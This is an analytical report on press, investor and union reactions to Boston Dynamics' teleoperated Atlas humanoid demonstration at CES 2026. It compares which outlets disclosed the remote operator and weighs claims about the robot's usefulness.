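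The other two finalists were a mobile solar generator that follows the sun and a swimming robot turtle for environmental research. CNET Group did call Atlas the best humanoid at the fair, but it did not publish scores or list the humanoids it had considered.

In Korea, *Hyundai's Atlas humanoid wins best robot award at CES 2026* (Byun, 2026) reported that "global media" had selected Atlas, but all five publications that Hyundai listed as voters belong to one group. *2026 Best of CES Winners, Awarded by CNET Group* (Consumer Technology Association, 2026) explains that the group collaborated on the awards with the association, which runs CES and so has an interest in its success. There is no sign that the association influenced the choice of Atlas.

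Engadget (2026) gave its prize for best robot to SwitchBot's Onero H1, the wheeled robot that Ulanoff had watched fail to close a washing machine on a half-loaded garment. Engadget acknowledged that the demonstration it saw was limited. It chose the Onero because SwitchBot promised to sell it in 2026 for less than $10,000, while few companies behind the show's many other impressive robots would commit to selling theirs. Neither this prize, given for availability, nor CNET Group's, given for a good walk and a good design, depended on how often the robot succeeded at its job.

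### A modest show with bigger news behind it

Crowe, who had called the demonstration "low-key", thought it was a fitting opening for CES. But Crowe considered the partnership with Google DeepMind more important, because humanoids will be useful for many purposes only if they can go beyond pre-programmed routines. On this view, improving their AI matters more than improving their walk, because walking is no longer what holds humanoids back.

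Boston Dynamics' own chief executive at the time, Playter, held a similar view. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) quotes him telling a panel at the fair that the company had been doing "YouTube-video parkour" ten years earlier and that "the hard stuff is useful work". At an event where his own company was demonstrating a robot that did no work, he also told Crowe's publication that most other companies were "doing demos" or selling robots as platforms and hoping somebody else would find the applications. The Scientific American article also mocks a humanoid's preprogrammed wave at Mandalay Bay, where Atlas was shown, but it does not name the robot, so this should not count as a verdict on Atlas.

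TelecomTV's *Humanoid robots take centre stage at CES 2026* (2026) quotes a forecast by CCS Insight analysts that general-purpose humanoids would need "significant progress" in AI models that learn from the world. The analysts wrote it before the fair opened, so it supports Crowe's reasoning but is not a reaction to the Atlas demonstration.

The evidence on factory work supports Crowe's view of the walk, since handling unfamiliar parts is harder than walking. It is not yet known whether the DeepMind partnership will solve that problem. Crowe also pointed out that Boston Dynamics already worked on AI with the Toyota Research Institute and the RAI Institute, and that it was unclear what the new partnership would mean for them.

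Engadget's *Boston Dynamics unveils production-ready version of Atlas robot at CES 2026* (2026) went further than Crowe and left out the live demonstration. It covered the product, its specifications and its first recipients. This choice of news is defensible, but almost all of the information came from the companies. Reporters could check the walk themselves, although it was a smaller story.

### A rare risk

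Matt O'Brien, who covered the event for the Associated Press, noted that leading robot makers rarely show their humanoids live. In the version WBUR published, he also wrote that many experts still expect a long wait for humanlike robots that can do many different tasks, and that humanoids do not yet have the dexterity to threaten many jobs. He gave Boston Dynamics credit for daring to show Atlas live but did not treat its walk as proof that it is useful.

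Ulanoff's reports from the fair partly support the claim that such demonstrations are rare. He noted that Figure and 1X, two of Boston Dynamics' American competitors, did not show their latest humanoids at CES, and that Tesla's Optimus made only a brief appearance. But dozens of other humanoids performed in front of visitors, and some fell over. Chinese makers also showed theirs live, on television and in the Beijing half-marathon. Live performance was therefore unusual for the best-known American companies, but not for the industry. The easy routine Boston Dynamics had chosen also limited the risk.

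O'Brien also quoted Alex Panas, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey who had helped lead a robotics panel earlier that day. Panas said the question was what the technology would be used for, and that the answer "may look more humanoid" in some cases and not in others. He did not mention Atlas in the quoted remarks, so they are about the industry.

Whether Atlas needs legs for factory work is still a good question. Hyundai says that a human-shaped machine fits into buildings designed for people, so a factory does not have to be rebuilt around it. For parts sequencing on a level floor, though, a robot with arms and a wheeled base might do just as well and would be much less likely to fall. The stage walk showed that Atlas can use its legs, but not whether the job requires them.

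### "A remote-controlled toy"

The harshest comments came from Slashdot readers, under an Associated Press story that WBUR also carried. These are pseudonymous lay opinions, and several of the 38 comments are jokes about killer robots. One reader wrote that the companies had demonstrated "a remote-controlled toy". Another remembered that Atlas had been remote-controlled ten years earlier. A third wanted a robot that could fetch and pour a beer, and did not care whether it could walk.

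The strongest version of the complaint is that a person made the decisions and the robot did nothing useful. This is true of the stage run but not of Atlas in general, because it sorted car parts without anyone steering it, both at the booth and in the factory trial that CBS News filmed.

The word "toy" is wrong for another reason. A reader in the same discussion replied that the impressive part was the fluid movement and the balance, "and that part is not remote control", which is almost certainly correct.

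Another reader said the answer depended on the kind of remote control. If the engineer gave commands such as "go over here", the robot did most of the work itself, and in a factory some other system could supply the commands. If the robot copied a person's movements, as this reader believed Tesla's had, it was "just a party trick". This is the most useful comment in the discussion. Atlas was probably not copying anyone in Las Vegas, and "party trick" is too dismissive even for a robot that copies a person, because it still has to keep its own balance.

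One sceptic thought the robot had moved just as fluidly in Boston Dynamics' videos from ten years earlier, and concluded that the company had either faked those videos or made little progress since. A better explanation is improved reliability. If one live attempt now looks as good as the best of many takes did then, the robot has probably improved, even though a viewer sees no difference.

### Investors in Seoul

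Investors reacted more strongly than any journalist. Hyundai Motor's shares rose by as much as 14.9 per cent on 7 January, while the Korean market rose 1.2 per cent (Lee and Yang, 2026, *Hyundai Motor shares rise 15% to hit record high*). Transport Topics' *Hyundai's Value Leaps Past GM's on Robotics* reported that by 21 January the shares had gained 85 per cent since the start of the year, making Hyundai worth $76.4 billion, more than General Motors. That implies an increase of about $35 billion in three weeks.

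Transport Topics dated the start of the rally to the unveiling of Atlas. But Shin Yoon-chul, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, told Lee and Yang that the Atlas announcement could not fully explain the jump on 7 January. He noted that the company had shown the product only as a static mock-up, and he thought investors were hoping for a deeper partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive had met Hyundai's chairman at CES.

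The timing supports Shin's doubts. The presentation was due to end at 6:45 a.m. on 6 January in Seoul, before the stock exchange opened, so investors could respond to the walk for a full day of trading before the share-price jump Shin was discussing. The shares rose sharply again on 13 January, by 10.6 per cent. The Asia Business Daily's *A 10% Surge in a Day* linked that rise to hopes that Boston Dynamics would go public.

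Analysts who welcomed the rally also based their case on Hyundai's business rather than on the walk. In The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor shares rally on humanoid robot prowess* (2026), Yoo Ji-woong of Daol Investment & Securities argued that humanoids on the main assembly lines would lower Hyundai's production costs. Yoo believed that only Hyundai and Tesla could take the lead in putting humanoids into their car plants within three years, and raised the target price to 640,000 won a share, 29 per cent above the record of 20 January. Park Kwang-rae of Shinhan Investment & Securities said Hyundai's steady cash flow would let it keep investing.

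Unlike most robot makers, Hyundai has its own factories and the money to wait. But Yoo's argument about costs also requires Atlas to work quickly and with few errors. Boston Dynamics had published no figures for either, and the robot's clean walk in the demonstration didn't show how fast or accurately it could work.

Press coverage may also have pushed the share price up. When the shares rose more than 8 per cent on 19 January, The Asia Business Daily's *[Feature Stock] Hyundai Motor Surges Over 8% on Robot Momentum* (2026) reported that industry sources credited favourable stories in the foreign media. It quoted Euronews as writing that the public demonstration had proved Atlas was "no longer just a prototype". But the robot that gave the demonstration was the prototype, so any investors who bought shares because of that sentence were relying on a confusion between the two machines on the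 stage.

### The union's reading

Hyundai's workers also took the plan seriously and disliked it. Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026) reported that their union warned of "employment shocks" from the robots in an internal letter on 22 January. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) quoted the union as saying the robots were "aimed at cutting labor costs" and that none could enter a workplace without its agreement. The Asia Business Daily reported that the union called Atlas unwelcome to workers "no matter the circumstances".

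The union and the stock analysts agreed about the plan's purpose but disagreed about whether it was good. Yoo recommended the shares because robots would make cars cheaper to build, and the union objected for much the same reason. Hyundai, however, said the aim was a safer workplace.

O'Brien's remark about dexterity and the slow pace of production both suggest that jobs were not in immediate danger. The union still had good reason to act early, whether or not it believed Atlas was ready, because it could bargain more easily before the robots arrived than after Hyundai had installed thousands of them. The dispute continued, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) reports that the robots were among the issues in a partial strike in July.

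### Who mentioned the engineer?

The Associated Press mentioned the engineer from the start, in a shorter, earlier version of the report that WBUR later carried in full. Crowe called the demonstration teleoperated. Even the admiring *Hyundai-owned Boston Dynamics unveils humanoid robot Atlas, stuns audience* (Nigam, 2026) said that someone was operating the robot remotely.

Ulanoff did not mention the engineer in either of his articles. His first report, for TechRadar, contrasted the public demonstration with the company's edited videos, and his second praised how easily the robot stood up and stepped forward. CNET Group's reasons for its award and Hyundai's announcement of the prize don't mention the engineer either.

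| Source | Engineer mentioned? | Treatment of the live run |
|---|---|---|
| WBUR | yes | fluid, "appeared flawless" |
| Crowe | yes | "low-key" |
| Nigam | yes | smooth and balanced |
| TechRadar, both articles | no | first public showing, effortless movement |
| Yeo and Bell | no | "naturalistic walking gait" |
| The Asia Business Daily, 19 January | no | first public showing |
| Engadget, news report | no | not covered |

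How much it matters that a writer left out the engineer operating the robot depends on what the writer was praising. CNET Group praised the gait, which the robot's software produced, so its verdict would have been just as fair if it had mentioned the engineer. Engadget did not describe the walk, so it had no reason to mention the engineer.

The omission is more serious in Ulanoff's second article. He wrote that one rival humanoid "appeared to be teleoperated" and that another gave no sign of doing much "without someone pulling the digital strings in the background". He then credited Atlas with a better sense of its surroundings than most of the competition. A reader would naturally conclude that Atlas had found its own way around the stage. Ulanoff may have been thinking of the autonomous work at the booth, but he did not distinguish it from the stage performance.

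Even accounts that mentioned the engineer could leave readers with an inaccurate picture. The Slashdot readers knew about the engineer, and some concluded that this person had done everything. Nigam disclosed the remote control but also wrote that Atlas was powered by AI developed with Google DeepMind and had impressed audiences with its fluid movements. The companies had only just announced that partnership, so it cannot have produced the walk. The Associated Press mentioned the engineer, then reported Jackowski's assurance that Atlas would normally move around on its own, which was a company's forecast about a robot that was not yet at work.
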